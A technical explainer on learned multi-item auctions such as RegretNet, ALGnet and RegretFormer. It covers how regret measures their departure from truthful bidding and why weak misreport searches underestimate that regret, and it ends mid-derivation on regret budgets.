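# Auditing one learned model with deviations found by another

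## Learned auctions and what regret measures

A learned auction is a well-studied example of a machine-learning system that has to work properly even when its users act in their own interest. A neural network takes in bids and decides who receives which item and what each bidder pays, and the designer wants honest bidding to be the best choice for everyone. To test the auction, researchers search for deviations from honest bidding that leave a bidder better off, and they report the largest gain they find. The search can miss the best deviation, which makes the auction look more robust than it is. One way to catch this is to try deviations found against one network on another. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) proposed this check for auctions.

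### Bidders, bids and truthfulness

The standard model has $n$ bidders and $m$ items. Bidder $i$ privately values item $j$ at $v_{ij}$. Her valuations are additive if a bundle is worth exactly the sum of her values for its items, which rules out cases such as a left shoe that is useless without the right one. A valuation profile $v$ lists every bidder's true value for each item. The auctioneer knows the probability distribution that $v$ is drawn from but doesn't see $v$ itself. The auctioneer sees a bid profile $b$, in which each bidder reports one number per item, and these numbers need not be her true values.

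A mechanism is a rule that turns bids into an allocation and payments. The allocation $g_i(b)$ gives the probability with which bidder $i$ receives each item, and $p_i(b)$ is the amount she pays. For any one item the probabilities across bidders add up to at most 1, and if they add up to less, the item sometimes stays unsold. Bidder $i$'s utility is the value of what she receives minus what she pays:

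$$u_i(v_i, b) = v_i(g_i(b)) - p_i(b)$$

The bids determine the allocation and the price, while her true valuation $v_i$ determines what the allocation is worth to her.

Designers usually want a mechanism to be individually rational and truthful. It is individually rational if a bidder who bids truthfully never ends up with negative utility. It is truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), if no bidder can gain from a misreport (a bid that differs from her true valuation), whatever the others bid. If honest bidding is always optimal, the auctioneer can expect honest bids, and expected revenue is the average of $\sum_i p_i(v)$ over valuation profiles. Without truthfulness, that average is still calculated from honest bids, even though some bidders could gain by misreporting.

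### Regret

Regret puts a number on how far a mechanism falls short of truthfulness. On a given valuation profile, bidder $i$'s regret is the most she could gain by misreporting while the other bids stay fixed:

$$r_i(v) = \max_{b_i}\; u_i(v_i, (b_i, v_{-i})) - u_i(v_i, v)$$

Here $v_{-i}$ denotes the valuations of all bidders except $i$. Regret is never negative because the maximum is taken over bids that include the truthful one.

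Suppose a bidder values an item at 0.8 and a rival bids 0.5. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. A truthful bid of 0.8 wins but leaves a utility of 0, while a bid of 0.51 wins and leaves 0.29. Lowering the bid further toward 0.5 brings the gain arbitrarily close to 0.3, so regret is 0.3. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The truthful bid wins at a price of 0.5 and leaves a utility of 0.3. Any other bid above 0.5 gives the same result, and any bid below 0.5 loses the item and earns nothing, so regret is 0.

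An auction can show zero regret at a single profile without being truthful. Had the rival bid 0.9, the first-price auction would have shown no regret either, since the bidder could win only by paying more than 0.8. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2019) therefore averages regret over random valuation profiles. If every profile has some chance of occurring, a mechanism is truthful exactly when this average is zero for every bidder. For the first-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the average is 1/6 per bidder.

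The same small auction shows how regret can make a revenue figure misleading. In equilibrium, each bidder in a first-price auction bids half her value, so revenue averages 1/3. A second-price auction also earns 1/3, the average of the lower value. Computing first-price revenue as though both bidders told the truth gives 2/3, the average of the higher value. That makes the first-price auction look much better than even the best truthful auction, a second-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2, which earns 5/12.

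### Why multi-item auctions are learned

Roger Myerson derived the revenue-maximising auction for a single item in 1981. Nobody has found a general counterpart for two or more items. According to *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026), exact solutions for truthful auctions with several bidders and several items are known only in very restricted cases, chiefly two items whose values can take just two levels. Even the case of two bidders and two items with uniformly distributed values remains unsolved.

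Part of the difficulty is that selling items separately can lose revenue even when valuations are additive. With one bidder and two items, each worth a uniform random amount between 0 and 1, the best separate prices earn 0.5 on average. A single price for the pair earns 0.544, and the optimal mechanism earns about 0.550. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, attribute the wider problem to the truthfulness constraint. With one item, an allocation rule can be made truthful if a bidder's chance of winning never falls as her bid rises, and the payments follow from that rule. With several items, the constraint becomes cyclic monotonicity, a condition on cycles of possible valuations, which seldom yields a formula. The optimal mechanism may also need a long menu of bundles and lotteries.

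Before using neural networks to design auctions, researchers put the values on a finite grid and solved a linear program. With $k$ levels per value, there are $k^{nm}$ valuation profiles, each with its own truthfulness constraints. Dütting and colleagues tried this for two bidders and three items with only five levels per value. The program had about four million constraints and took 69 hours to solve. Because the grid was coarse, the resulting auction sometimes charged bidders more than their items were worth to them.

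### RegretNet

Their alternative was RegretNet, a neural network that is itself the mechanism. Its two parts both take all $nm$ bids as input.

The allocation network computes a score for every bidder on every item, plus one for a dummy bidder. A softmax function turns the scores for each item into probabilities that sum to 1, and the dummy's share is the chance that the item stays unsold. The payment network outputs a fraction $\tilde{p}_i$ between 0 and 1 for each bidder, and she pays that fraction of what her allocation is worth according to her own bid:

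$$p_i = \tilde{p}_i \sum_j z_{ij}\, b_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is her probability of receiving item $j$. A truthful bidder can therefore never pay more than her expected value, so individual rationality holds by construction.

Truthfulness has no such guarantee. It depends on the loss function, which rewards revenue and penalises estimated regret. For network weights $w$ and a sample of $K$ valuation profiles, the loss is

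$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i} p_i^w(v^{(k)}) \;+\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, \hat r_i(w) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \hat r_i(w)\Big)^2$$

The first term is negative revenue, and $\hat r_i$ is bidder $i$'s average regret on the sample. Training alternates between adjusting the weights to lower the loss and raising each multiplier $\lambda_i$ in proportion to the remaining regret, so the penalty on a persistent violation keeps growing. Evaluating $\hat r_i$ requires good misreports, which the training procedure finds by gradient search.

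Papers in this area label an experiment by its size, so a 3×10 auction has three bidders and ten items. Unless a paper states otherwise, each bidder's value for each item is an independent uniform draw from [0,1]. Revenue is a sum over bidders, but regret is an average, so a regret of 0.001 in a 3×10 auction means the three bidders' individual gains add up to 0.003.

RegretNet did well by these measures. In the 2×2 auction it earned 0.878 with a regret below 0.001, while the best truthful auction found by an earlier computational method earned 0.862. The approach also scaled to the 5×10 auction, which is far too large for the linear program. In the 1×2 auction it earned 0.554, slightly more than the 0.550 maximum for any truthful auction. Dütting and colleagues attribute the excess to the small remaining regret.

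### Reading revenue beside regret

Revenue above the theoretical maximum is a warning sign, but only where the maximum is known. The exact maximum for the 2×2 setting is unknown, but Jiang and colleagues proved in June 2026 that no truthful auction can earn more than 0.892. The table compares that bound with the revenue of several mechanisms. Two of the rows show versions of RegretNet that Ivanov and colleagues retrained with estimated regret capped at a set share of revenue.

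| Mechanism (2×2, uniform values) | Revenue | Average regret | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction for each item | 0.667 | 0 | Ivanov and colleagues |
| Myerson's auction for each item | 0.833 | 0 | Ivanov and colleagues |
| Myerson's auction for the pair | 0.839 | 0 | Ivanov and colleagues |
| RegretNet, regret cap 0.01% | 0.825 | 0.00005 | Ivanov and colleagues |
| RegretNet, original training | 0.878 | below 0.001 | Dütting and colleagues |
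| RegretNet, regret cap 0.1% | 0.889 | 0.00055 | Ivanov and colleagues |
| RegretNet, as benchmarked in 2026 | 0.908 | 0.001 | Jiang and colleagues |
| First-price auction for each item, assuming honest bids | 1.333 | 0.333 | arithmetic |

RegretNet earns more revenue when its training tolerates more regret. Under the tight cap, it earns less than a separate Myerson auction for each item, which is perfectly truthful and needs no training. Its revenue of 0.908 in the 2026 benchmark is 0.016 above the ceiling for truthful mechanisms, so at least 0.016 of that revenue depends on the mechanism not being truthful. This excess is many times the reported regret of 0.001.

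For a single bidder, theory explains why so little regret can matter so much. Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game*, use a result, attributed to Noam Nisan, on converting a nearly truthful mechanism into a truthful one. If the original has expected revenue $P$ and expected regret $R$, there is a truthful mechanism that earns

$$(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{R})^2$$

In the proof, the seller publishes every outcome of the original mechanism as a menu, cuts all prices by a fraction $\eta$, and lets the bidder choose, which leaves her no reason to misreport. She may choose a cheaper entry than the one her honest bid originally produced. But that switch would have gained her at most her regret $r$ in the original mechanism, and the discount takes more money off expensive entries, so the original price of her choice is at most $r/\eta$ lower. Revenue is then at least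 $(1-\eta)(P - R/\eta)$, and setting $\eta = \sqrt{R/P}$ gives the formula.

Because the formula uses the square root of regret, small errors in regret can change the result substantially. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists a 1×2 RegretNet with revenue 0.553 and regret 0.00023, which the formula converts to a truthful revenue of 0.531. If the true regret were ten times larger, the truthful revenue would be 0.484, less than the 0.5 that two separate fixed prices earn. It is a major open question whether the same conversion works for several bidders, though Rahme and colleagues use $\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{R}$ to rank mechanisms in that case too. By their measure, an auction with revenue 1.00 and regret 0.01 ranks above one with revenue 1.01 and regret 0.02.

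### The cost of an exact answer

All of this assumes that the regret figure is right. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) points out that the regret of a RegretNet auction can only be measured empirically. Two errors can enter that measurement. The first comes from testing on a finite sample of valuation profiles. Dütting and colleagues prove that, with enough profiles, average regret on the sample is close to average regret over the whole distribution. The second error is failing to find the best misreport. Their theorem does not cover this error because it takes the maximum regret over misreports on each sampled profile as given.

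The most obvious way to compute regret is to try every bid. You et al. do this on a grid, with $Q$ possible bids for each item. With $m$ items, each bidder has $Q^m$ possible bids, so computing regret for all $n$ bidders takes on the order of $n \cdot Q^m$ evaluations of the mechanism for every valuation profile. They used $Q = 1{,}000$ because earlier work had found that a finer grid took more computation without revealing more regret. With two items, that gives each bidder a million possible bids per profile. On ALGnet, the learned auction of Rahme et al., exhaustive search with two items took 10.5 hours for one bidder, 25.5 hours for two and 86 hours for five.

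The number of bids to check grows in proportion to the number of bidders, but each extra item multiplies it by a thousand. A 3×10 auction has $10^{30}$ possible bids per bidder on each profile, so regret figures for auctions of that size come from searches that try only a tiny fraction of them.

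## How a search for the best misreport works

A finder is a procedure that searches for the most profitable misreport. It takes an auction network, a valuation profile and one bidder, and returns a misreport and the bidder's gain over bidding truthfully. The bidder could submit that misreport, so the gain is real, but a better misreport may exist. The search gap is the bidder's true regret minus the gain the finder returned.

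### Gradient ascent with restarts

Dütting and colleagues search by gradient ascent, which starts from a random bid and keeps changing it in the direction that raises the bidder's utility fastest. Three numbers control the search: the number of restarts $L$, the number of steps per restart $R$, and the step size $\gamma$. For bidder $i$ with true valuation $v_i$, it runs as follows:

1. Draw a random bid $b_i$, for instance from the distribution of valuations.
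2. Feed $b_i$ and the other bidders' valuations to the network, and compute bidder $i$'s utility using her true valuation.
3. Replace $b_i$ with $b_i + \gamma \nabla_{b_i} u_i(v_i, (b_i, v_{-i}))$. If the new bid falls outside the allowed range, move it back inside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the bid has moved $R$ times.
5. Do the same from $L$ random starts, keep the bid with the highest utility, and subtract the utility of the truthful bid.

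The gradient in step 3 comes from the audited network itself. Back-propagation, the standard way to train a neural network, works backwards from the output to find how each weight affects the loss. The same calculation can continue to the inputs, which here are the bids. The weights stay fixed and the bid changes. In RegretNet, where a bidder pays a fraction $\tilde p_i$ of the reported value of her allocation, raising her bid on item $k$ changes her utility at the rate

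$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial b_{ik}} = \sum_j (v_{ij} - \tilde p_i b_{ij})\frac{\partial z_{ij}}{\partial b_{ik}} \;-\; \tilde p_i z_{ik} \;-\; \Big(\sum_j z_{ij} b_{ij}\Big)\frac{\partial \tilde p_i}{\partial b_{ik}}$$

The first sum over items captures the change in her chances of winning, with each item weighted by its true value to her minus its price. The term $\tilde p_i z_{ik}$ appears because a higher bid raises her payment even if her allocation stays the same. The last term covers any change in the fraction she pays. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the whole gradient, but the finder needs access to the weights.

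A smoothed first-price auction shows what the settings do. A bidder again values an item at 0.8, and her rival bids 0.5. A bid of $b$ now wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-20(b-0.5)})$, and she pays her bid if she wins. She earns nothing by bidding truthfully and 0.185 on average with the best bid, which is about 0.565. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a search that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.80, 0.70, 0.61, 0.55 and 0.57, and soon settles at the best bid.

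A search that starts at 0.1 goes much more slowly. A bid that low almost never wins, so changing it slightly makes hardly any difference to utility and the gradient is close to zero. After 25 steps the bid has only reached 0.11, and it needs roughly 130 steps to get near the peak. A larger $\gamma$ would speed up this search but would hurt the one from 0.9, because with $\gamma = 1$ its first step lands below zero. Dütting and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so its first step from 0.1 would be about as long as its first step from 0.9.

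Restarts matter when utility has several peaks, because gradient ascent usually climbs whichever one is uphill from its starting point. If a share $q$ of random starts leads to the highest peak, all $L$ starts miss it with probability $(1-q)^L$. In practice $q$ is unknown, but if it were 1%, a hundred starts would miss the highest peak 37% of the time, and a thousand would miss it 0.004% of the time.

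To test a finished auction, Dütting and colleagues ran 1,000 restarts of 2,000 steps each, with a step size of 0.1, on each of 10,000 valuation profiles, for a total of 20 billion steps per bidder. Training uses a much lighter search. It keeps one misreport for each bidder and profile, moves it 25 steps before each update of the network's weights, and resumes from there the next time the same profile comes up. Over the maximum of 80 passes through the data, a misreport moves at most 2,000 steps, as many as in one restart of the final test, but the network keeps changing in the meantime.

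Each weight update holds the current misreport fixed and adjusts the network to make that misreport less profitable. The gradient is correct if the misreport is the best one, because a tiny change in the bid has no first-order effect on utility at a smooth maximum. If the search has stopped at a worse bid, the update makes that bid less profitable but may leave the best misreport as profitable as before.

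An appendix to the RegretNet paper illustrates the search on a trained auction with one bidder, two items and almost no regret. The bidder's true valuation is (0.1, 0.8). The search starts with ten random bids and moves each one 20 steps across a heat map that shows the gain from every possible misreport.

A search can succeed without ending at the truthful bid. The exact optimal auction here sells either item for 2/3 or both for about 0.862. The bidder does best by buying only the second item, which leaves her a utility of 0.133. A bid of (0.05, 0.9) leads to the same purchase at the same price, so it gives her the same utility as bidding truthfully. The evidence of low regret is that no restart finds a gain, wherever the bids end up.

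### Random sampling

A simpler finder draws $N$ random bids, evaluates each one and keeps the best. This is gradient search with $R = 0$. It needs only the network's outputs, and it works on mechanisms with sudden jumps, where gradients can be misleading.

The ordinary first-price auction has such a jump. With a value of 0.8 and a rival bid of 0.5, lowering any winning bid saves money, so the gradient pushes the bid down. Once a step takes it below 0.5 the bidder loses, the gradient becomes zero and the search stops at a worthless bid. A careful implementation therefore keeps the best bid along the whole path. Random sampling avoids the problem. The best of $N$ uniform bids between 0 and 1 gains on average

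$$0.3 - \frac{1 - 0.7^{\,N+1}}{N+1}$$

which is 0.211 for 10 bids, 0.290 for 100 and 0.299 for 1,000. The true regret is 0.3.

Sampling becomes much less effective as the number of items grows. Suppose a bid has to be within 0.05 of the best misreport on every item to capture most of the gain. If bids are drawn uniformly and the best misreport isn't close to the edge of the range, the chance that a draw succeeds with $m$ items is $0.1^m$, which is 1% for two items and one in ten billion for ten. Gradient search is less affected because a start only has to land on the slope that leads to the peak. The starts can also be promising bids chosen in advance.

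### Training a network to misreport

Both gradient search and random sampling treat every valuation profile as a new problem. Rahme and colleagues reasoned that similar profiles should have similar best misreports, so a neural network could learn to predict them. Their system, ALGnet, pairs an auction network with a second network called the misreporter. The misreporter, $M^\varphi$, takes a valuation profile and returns a misreport for every bidder. Its loss is

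$$\mathcal{L}_r(\varphi, w) = -\,\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\sum_i u_i^w\big(v_i, ([M^\varphi(v)]_i, v_{-i})\big)\Big]$$

where $\varphi$ stands for the misreporter's weights and $w$ for the auction network's. Because of the minus sign, lowering the loss raises the bidders' utility. Each bidder's misreport is evaluated with everyone else bidding truthfully, as in the definition of regret. Gradients flow back from utility, through the auction network to the bids, and from the bids into the misreporter's weights. One misreporter serves all bidders: to get bidder $i$'s misreport, it reads the profile with her valuation listed first. When values lie between 0 and 1, a final sigmoid function keeps the bids in that range.

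The two networks train against each other. In each round, Rahme and colleagues draw 500 new profiles, update the misreporter 100 times and then update the auction network once. The auction network minimises

$$-\big(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{\hat R}\big) + \hat R$$

where $P$ is revenue and $\hat R$ is the bidders' total gain from the misreporter's bids. (A later equation in the paper flips the sign of $\sqrt{\hat R}$, which would reward small amounts of regret and is presumably a misprint.) The square root is steep near zero, so the pressure to remove regret increases as regret shrinks. But this pressure acts only on deviations that the misreporter has found. Early in training, Rahme and colleagues also reset the misreporter to fresh random weights every 800 or 1,600 rounds. They describe this as optional and found that it sped up training.

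Learning one function for all profiles is called amortisation, because it spreads the computation needed for the search over every profile the function is used on. For a new profile, a single pass through the misreporter replaces a full search. Training also no longer requires storing a misreport for each profile, so it can use new profiles in every round and follow a changing distribution. In one experiment, the upper limit on item values rose steadily from 1 to 2 during training. ALGnet kept adapting, while the standard RegretNet, trained on a fixed dataset, did not.

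Amortisation doesn't necessarily reduce the computation needed for training, though. ALGnet makes 100 misreporter updates for each auction update, compared with RegretNet's 25 bid updates. Over a full run of 160,000 rounds, ALGnet's misreporter processes 8 billion profiles, counting repeats. RegretNet's inner search processes at most 1.28 billion in the 2019 set-up.

A misreporter also introduces errors of its own. Let $R^*$ be the average total regret of a given auction network, $G(\varphi)$ the average total gain that the misreporter achieves, and $G^*$ the highest gain that any choice of its weights could achieve. The average search gap, summed over bidders, is then

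$$R^* - G(\varphi) = \underbrace{(R^* - G^*)}_{\text{limited capacity}} + \underbrace{(G^* - G(\varphi))}_{\text{incomplete training}}$$

The capacity error arises because one network of limited size has to produce a good misreport for every profile. Suppose the best misreport is (0, 0.7) for some profiles and (0.7, 0) for others that are very similar. The misreporter is a continuous function, so for some profiles between them it must output intermediate misreports such as (0.35, 0.35), which may win nothing. A larger network can switch more abruptly, but it still outputs only one misreport per bidder and profile. A gradient search with restarts can try both options on every profile.

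Incomplete training adds to the gap because the auction network changes every round and the misreporter has to adapt to each change. The misreporter's loss is also an average over profiles, so a large gain on only a few of them has little influence on what it learns.

The meaning of ALGnet's published regret figures therefore depends on whether the misreporter also produced them. Rahme and colleagues list an average regret of 0.00058 for the 2×2 auction, next to RegretNet's published figure of below 0.001, which comes from the search with 1,000 restarts of 2,000 steps. For ALGnet, the paper defines test regret as the true maximum over misreports, averaged over 10,000 profiles, but it doesn't specify how that maximum was found. If the numbers came from the misreporter, the comparison is between a single learned guess and an extensive search, so it can't show which auction is closer to truthful.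 If they came from a gradient search, the comparison would still depend on that search's settings, which the paper doesn't give.

### Checking every bid on a grid

An exhaustive grid search, like the one You and colleagues ran, needs no gradients and can't get stuck at an inferior local maximum. Its only error comes from bids that fall between grid points. With their 1,000 levels per item, every bid on an item is within about 0.0005 of a level. If changing the bid on one item changes utility at a rate of at most $s$, the grid search underestimates the gain from misreporting on $m$ items by at most about $0.0005 \cdot s \cdot m$. In the smoothed first-price auction, $s$ is below 1.2, so the error is at most about 0.0006 per item.

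A useful limit on $s$ is harder to establish for a trained network, so a fine grid gives a good estimate but not necessarily a proof. Integer programming can provide a proof for small networks.

The table compares the work each finder does for one bidder on one valuation profile.

| Finder | Needs from the auction network | Work per bidder and profile |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 1,000 bids | Outputs | 1,000 forward passes |
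| Gradient search, $L$ = 1,000 and $R$ = 2,000 | Outputs and gradients | 2 million forward and backward passes |
| Misreporter, once trained | Outputs (gradients during its training) | One pass through each network |
| Grid of 1,000 levels, two items | Outputs | 1 million forward passes |
| Grid of 1,000 levels, three items | Outputs | 1 billion forward passes |

For two items, the full grid takes fewer passes than RegretNet's gradient search and isn't affected by local peaks. The grid no longer takes fewer passes when there are three items. The gradient search still takes the same number of steps, but they may not be enough, because a smaller share of random starts may lead to the best peak.

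### Direct and borrowed deviations

Any of these finders can run on the network under audit or on a different one. A deviation is direct if the finder searched for it on the audited network. It is borrowed if the finder searched on another network and the auditor then tried the resulting bid on the audited one. Suppose $b_i^A(v)$ is a misreport found on network A. Its gain on network B is

$$u_i^B\big(v_i, (b_i^A(v), v_{-i})\big) - u_i^B(v_i, v)$$

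Computing the gain from the misreport on B takes two evaluations of B, one with the misreport and one with the truthful bid. It doesn't require B's weights or gradients. The gain can be negative because the search on A did not test the misreport on B.

The smoothed first-price auction, whose best misreport is a bid of 0.565, can serve as network A. Network B is the same auction with its winning threshold moved from 0.5 to 0.6. A bid of 0.565 gains 0.078 on B, which proves that B isn't truthful. But a direct search on B would find a bid of about 0.64, which gains 0.110. In a second-price auction with the same rival bid of 0.5, a bid of 0.565 wins at the same price as the truthful bid, so it gains nothing.

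ALGnet's misreporter trains on the utilities produced by ALGnet's auction network, so its deviations are direct for that auction, even though the misreporter is a separate network. If an auditor fed the same misreports to a RegretNet, they would be borrowed, because they were found against a different auction. Training a new misreporter against the RegretNet would produce direct deviations for it.

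RegretNet's training combines borrowing a misreport with searching for one. It stores the misreport it finds for each profile and starts from it on the next pass through the data. By then the weights have changed, so the misreport is in effect borrowed from an older version of the network, and the next 25 steps adapt it to the current weights. An auditor can do the same with two separate auctions by starting the search on one from a bid found on the other. In the example, gradient ascent on B would move the bid from 0.565 to about 0.64 and raise the gain from 0.078 to 0.110. The final bid is a direct deviation because the search used B's own gradients.

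## Why a weak search makes a mechanism look more truthful

A finder tries only some of the possible bids, so the gain it finds cannot exceed the true regret. A weak search therefore lowers the estimated regret and makes a mechanism look more truthful than it is.

### Estimated regret is a lower bound

Let $\Delta_i(b_i; v)$ be bidder $i$'s gain from bidding $b_i$ instead of her true valuation on profile $v$. Let $T$ be the set of bids that the finder tries, all of them within the allowed range and one of them truthful. Then

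$$\hat r_i(v) = \max_{b_i \in T} \Delta_i(b_i; v) \;\le\; \max_{b_i} \Delta_i(b_i; v) = r_i(v)$$

because the second maximum covers every bid in $T$ and all the others too. The difference $r_i(v) - \hat r_i(v)$ is the search gap. Since the inequality holds for each bidder on each profile, it also holds for the averages over the same profiles. The two averages are equal only if the finder reaches a best misreport for every bidder on every profile.

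If two auditors draw different profiles, the average from a weak search can exceed the average from a strong one by luck. This sampling error can go in either direction and shrinks as the auditors add profiles. The search gap always lowers the estimate, and adding profiles doesn't reduce it, so the estimate converges to a number that is too low.

When two finders run on the same profiles, the auditor should keep the larger gain on each profile rather than average the two, as one would with noisy measurements. A deviation actually achieves each gain, so the larger one is closer to the maximum.

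A search can miss a sizeable part of the maximum gain even in small auctions. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) modified RegretNet so that an integer program could compute the exact maximum gain on a profile. With two items and one or two bidders, the average gain found by a 1,000-step gradient search was between 53% and 84% of the exact average.

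The comparison used different random profiles for the two averages, 3,000 for the gradient search and 1,000 for the integer program, but sampling luck is unlikely to explain the gap between them. For one bidder in a 2×2 network, the averages were 0.009 and 0.014, and the reported spread implies a standard error of about 0.0006 in the difference.

### Missing a narrow hill

Suppose a bidder can bid anything from 0 to 1 on a single item, and her gain from misreporting, as a function of her bid, has two hills. A broad hill covers almost the whole range and peaks at 0.002. A narrow hill, 0.02 wide, peaks at 0.15, so her regret, the largest gain she can get, is 0.15. Gradient ascent reaches the higher peak only if it starts on the narrow hill, which happens for 2% of uniform random starts. From anywhere else it climbs the broad hill and finds a gain of at most 0.002.

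With one start, the average reported gain is

$$0.98 \times 0.002 + 0.02 \times 0.15 \approx 0.005$$

which is about a thirtieth of the true regret. With $L$ starts the average is $0.15 - 0.148 \times 0.98^L$.

| Starts | Chance of finding the narrow hill | Average reported regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.005 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.029 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.130 |
| 1,000 | above 99.99% | 0.150 |

Suppose an auditor runs one start on each of 10,000 profiles like this one, with the narrow hill in a different place each time. The average is about 0.005, with a standard error of 0.0002. That looks precise, and repeating the test would give nearly the same figure.

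The individual gains would be 0.15 on about 2% of profiles and 0.002 on the rest. A mechanism with rare but severe violations would produce the same pattern. The auditor can distinguish such a mechanism from a weak search by running the search again on the same profiles from new starting points. If the large gains turn up on different profiles the second time, the search is missing most of them.

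With more items, a hill doesn't have to be narrow for a search to miss it. Suppose the starts that lead to the best misreport fill a region half as wide as the range of bids on every item. With two items, the region covers a quarter of all possible bids, and ten random starts hit it 94% of the time. With ten items it covers one part in 1,024, so the chance that 1,000 starts hit it at least once is

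$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 62\%$$

For 1,000 starts to have a 99% chance of success, the region must span about 7% of each item's range when there are two items, or about 58% when there are ten.

### Stepping off the hill

A search that starts on the narrow hill can still leave it on the first step. Suppose the hill lies between bids of 0.60 and 0.62, with its peak at 0.61, and the search starts at 0.605. The gradient correctly points towards a higher bid, but a step larger than 0.015 moves the bid past the hill.

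Auction researchers usually run this search with Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). The step size $\gamma$ roughly limits how far each step can go, however steep the slope. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the first step takes the bid from 0.605 to 0.705, a distance five times the width of the narrow hill, and the search continues from the broad hill. With $\gamma = 0.001$, the bid reaches the narrow hill's peak in five steps, drifts slightly past it and comes back.

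Plain gradient ascent would do worse here, because it multiplies $\gamma$ by the slope and narrow hills are steep. If the hill has straight sides, its slope is about 15. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the first step would be 1.5 long, more than the whole range of bids. Even $\gamma = 0.001$ would move the bid past the peak to the far edge of the hill.

A finder that keeps the best bid along its path would return the starting bid here, which gains about 0.075. The procedure that You and colleagues describe compares only the final bids of the $L$ runs, so it would report the gain of 0.002 from the broad hill.

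A search with very small steps may stop before it reaches the peak. In 300 steps of 0.001, a bid can move by only about 0.3 on each item, which is too little if the peak is further away than that. Longer runs fix this but take more computing time.

### The search runs through the audited network

The shape of these hills and the gradients that guide the search both depend on the auction network. Ivanov and colleagues raised this as a problem for their own results. Their network, RegretFormer, has attention layers, which combine information from different bids using weights that depend on the bids. They estimated its regret by back-propagating through those layers, and RegretNet's by back-propagating through ordinary fully connected layers. In the 3×10 auction, RegretFormer had about 363,000 parameters and RegretNet about 91,000. Even with identical settings for $L$, $R$ and $\gamma$, the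 search could work well on one network and badly on the other.

This can happen when the network's output hardly changes over large ranges of bids. The extreme case is the ordinary first-price auction, where every losing bid has a gradient of zero.

Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler (2023), in *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets*, replace that auction's all-or-nothing allocation with a softmax whose temperature $\tau$ controls how gradual it is. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the softmax approaches the original rule. The smoothed first-price auction from the previous section, where the bidder's value is 0.8 and her rival bids 0.5, uses a softmax with $\tau = 0.05$. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.01 makes the auction sharper, with these effects:

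| | $\tau = 0.05$ | $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0.185 | 0.258 |
| Gradient at a bid of 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.0000001 |

The sharper auction has more regret, but a search that starts from a low bid has almost no gradient to follow. Adam would still take nearly full steps from a bid of 0.3, but it adds a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the denominator of each update. At a bid of 0.1, the gradient in the sharper auction is about $3 \times 10^{-16}$, far below that constant, so the bid barely moves.

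Trained auction networks can become sharp in the same way. RegretNet and RegretFormer both use a softmax for the allocation, and training can make it sharper by scaling up its input scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature. Both networks also use tanh in their hidden layers and a sigmoid for payments, and these functions flatten out when their inputs are large. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but about 0.01 at an input of 3. Back-propagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so two tanh layers with inputs near 3 shrink the gradient by a factor of about 10,000.

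Other networks may have plenty of slope but too many small peaks, each of which can trap a search run. You et al. needed a much larger and more varied set of starting bids for RegretFormer than for RegretNet or ALGnet, which they attribute to a "highly complex misreport landscape".

A search can find a larger share of the regret in one network than in another for the same auction. In the 1×2 auction, the 1,000-step search used by Curry and colleagues found 84% of the exact average regret on one version of the network and 70% on another.

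For two networks A and B with true regret $R$, estimated regret $\hat R$ and average search gap $S$,

$$R_A - R_B = (\hat R_A - \hat R_B) + (S_A - S_B)$$

If two networks have equal regret estimates, their true regrets differ by the difference in their search gaps. Suppose network A has a single broad hill that peaks at 0.005, and network B has the two hills from the earlier example. A search with one start returns about 0.005 for both, although B's true regret is thirty times larger.

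This matters most when researchers compare revenue at similar levels of estimated regret. In the 3×10 auction, with the regret budget set at 0.1% of revenue, Ivanov and colleagues obtained revenue of 6.121 from RegretFormer, with an estimated regret of 0.0018, and 5.59 from RegretNet, with an estimated regret of 0.0020. RegretFormer might have been the better auction, or the search might have missed more of its regret. Ivanov and colleagues tested the second explanation by trying each network's misreports on the others.

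### Training against a weak finder

A weak search during training affects the auction as well as the measurement, because a violation the finder misses adds nothing to the penalty in the loss. In the two-hill example, the narrow hill adds 0.148 to true regret but only about 0.003 to the average estimate from one start, so its average penalty is about a fiftieth of what it should be. If the narrow hill also brings in revenue, training may keep it. The same applies to ALGnet, where Rahme and colleagues use the current misreporter as the finder.

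RegretNet's weight update treats the current misreport as a fixed bid, so training does not reward making violations harder for the next search to find. Missed violations remain because no term in the loss penalizes them, while the revenue term encourages any change that raises payments. Some of those changes may make the missed violations worse. Curry and colleagues compare RegretNet's training to adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from inputs altered to fool it. Gradient masking is a related problem in adversarial training.

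The regret budget that Ivanov and colleagues introduced doesn't remove the problem, because it also relies on the estimate. Let $P$ be revenue, $\hat R$ the bidders' total estimated regret and $B$ the budget as a share of revenue. After each update of the network, the multiplier $\lambda$ on the regret penalty changes by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + 0.5\left[\log\frac{\hat R}{P} - \log B\right]\right)$$

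The penalty grows when estimated regret is over budget and shrinks when it is under. Suppose the search finds a fraction $f$ of the true regret $R$, so that $\hat R = fR$. If training settles exactly at the budget, then $fR/P = B$, and true regret as a share of revenue is

$$\frac{R}{P} = \frac{B}{f}$$

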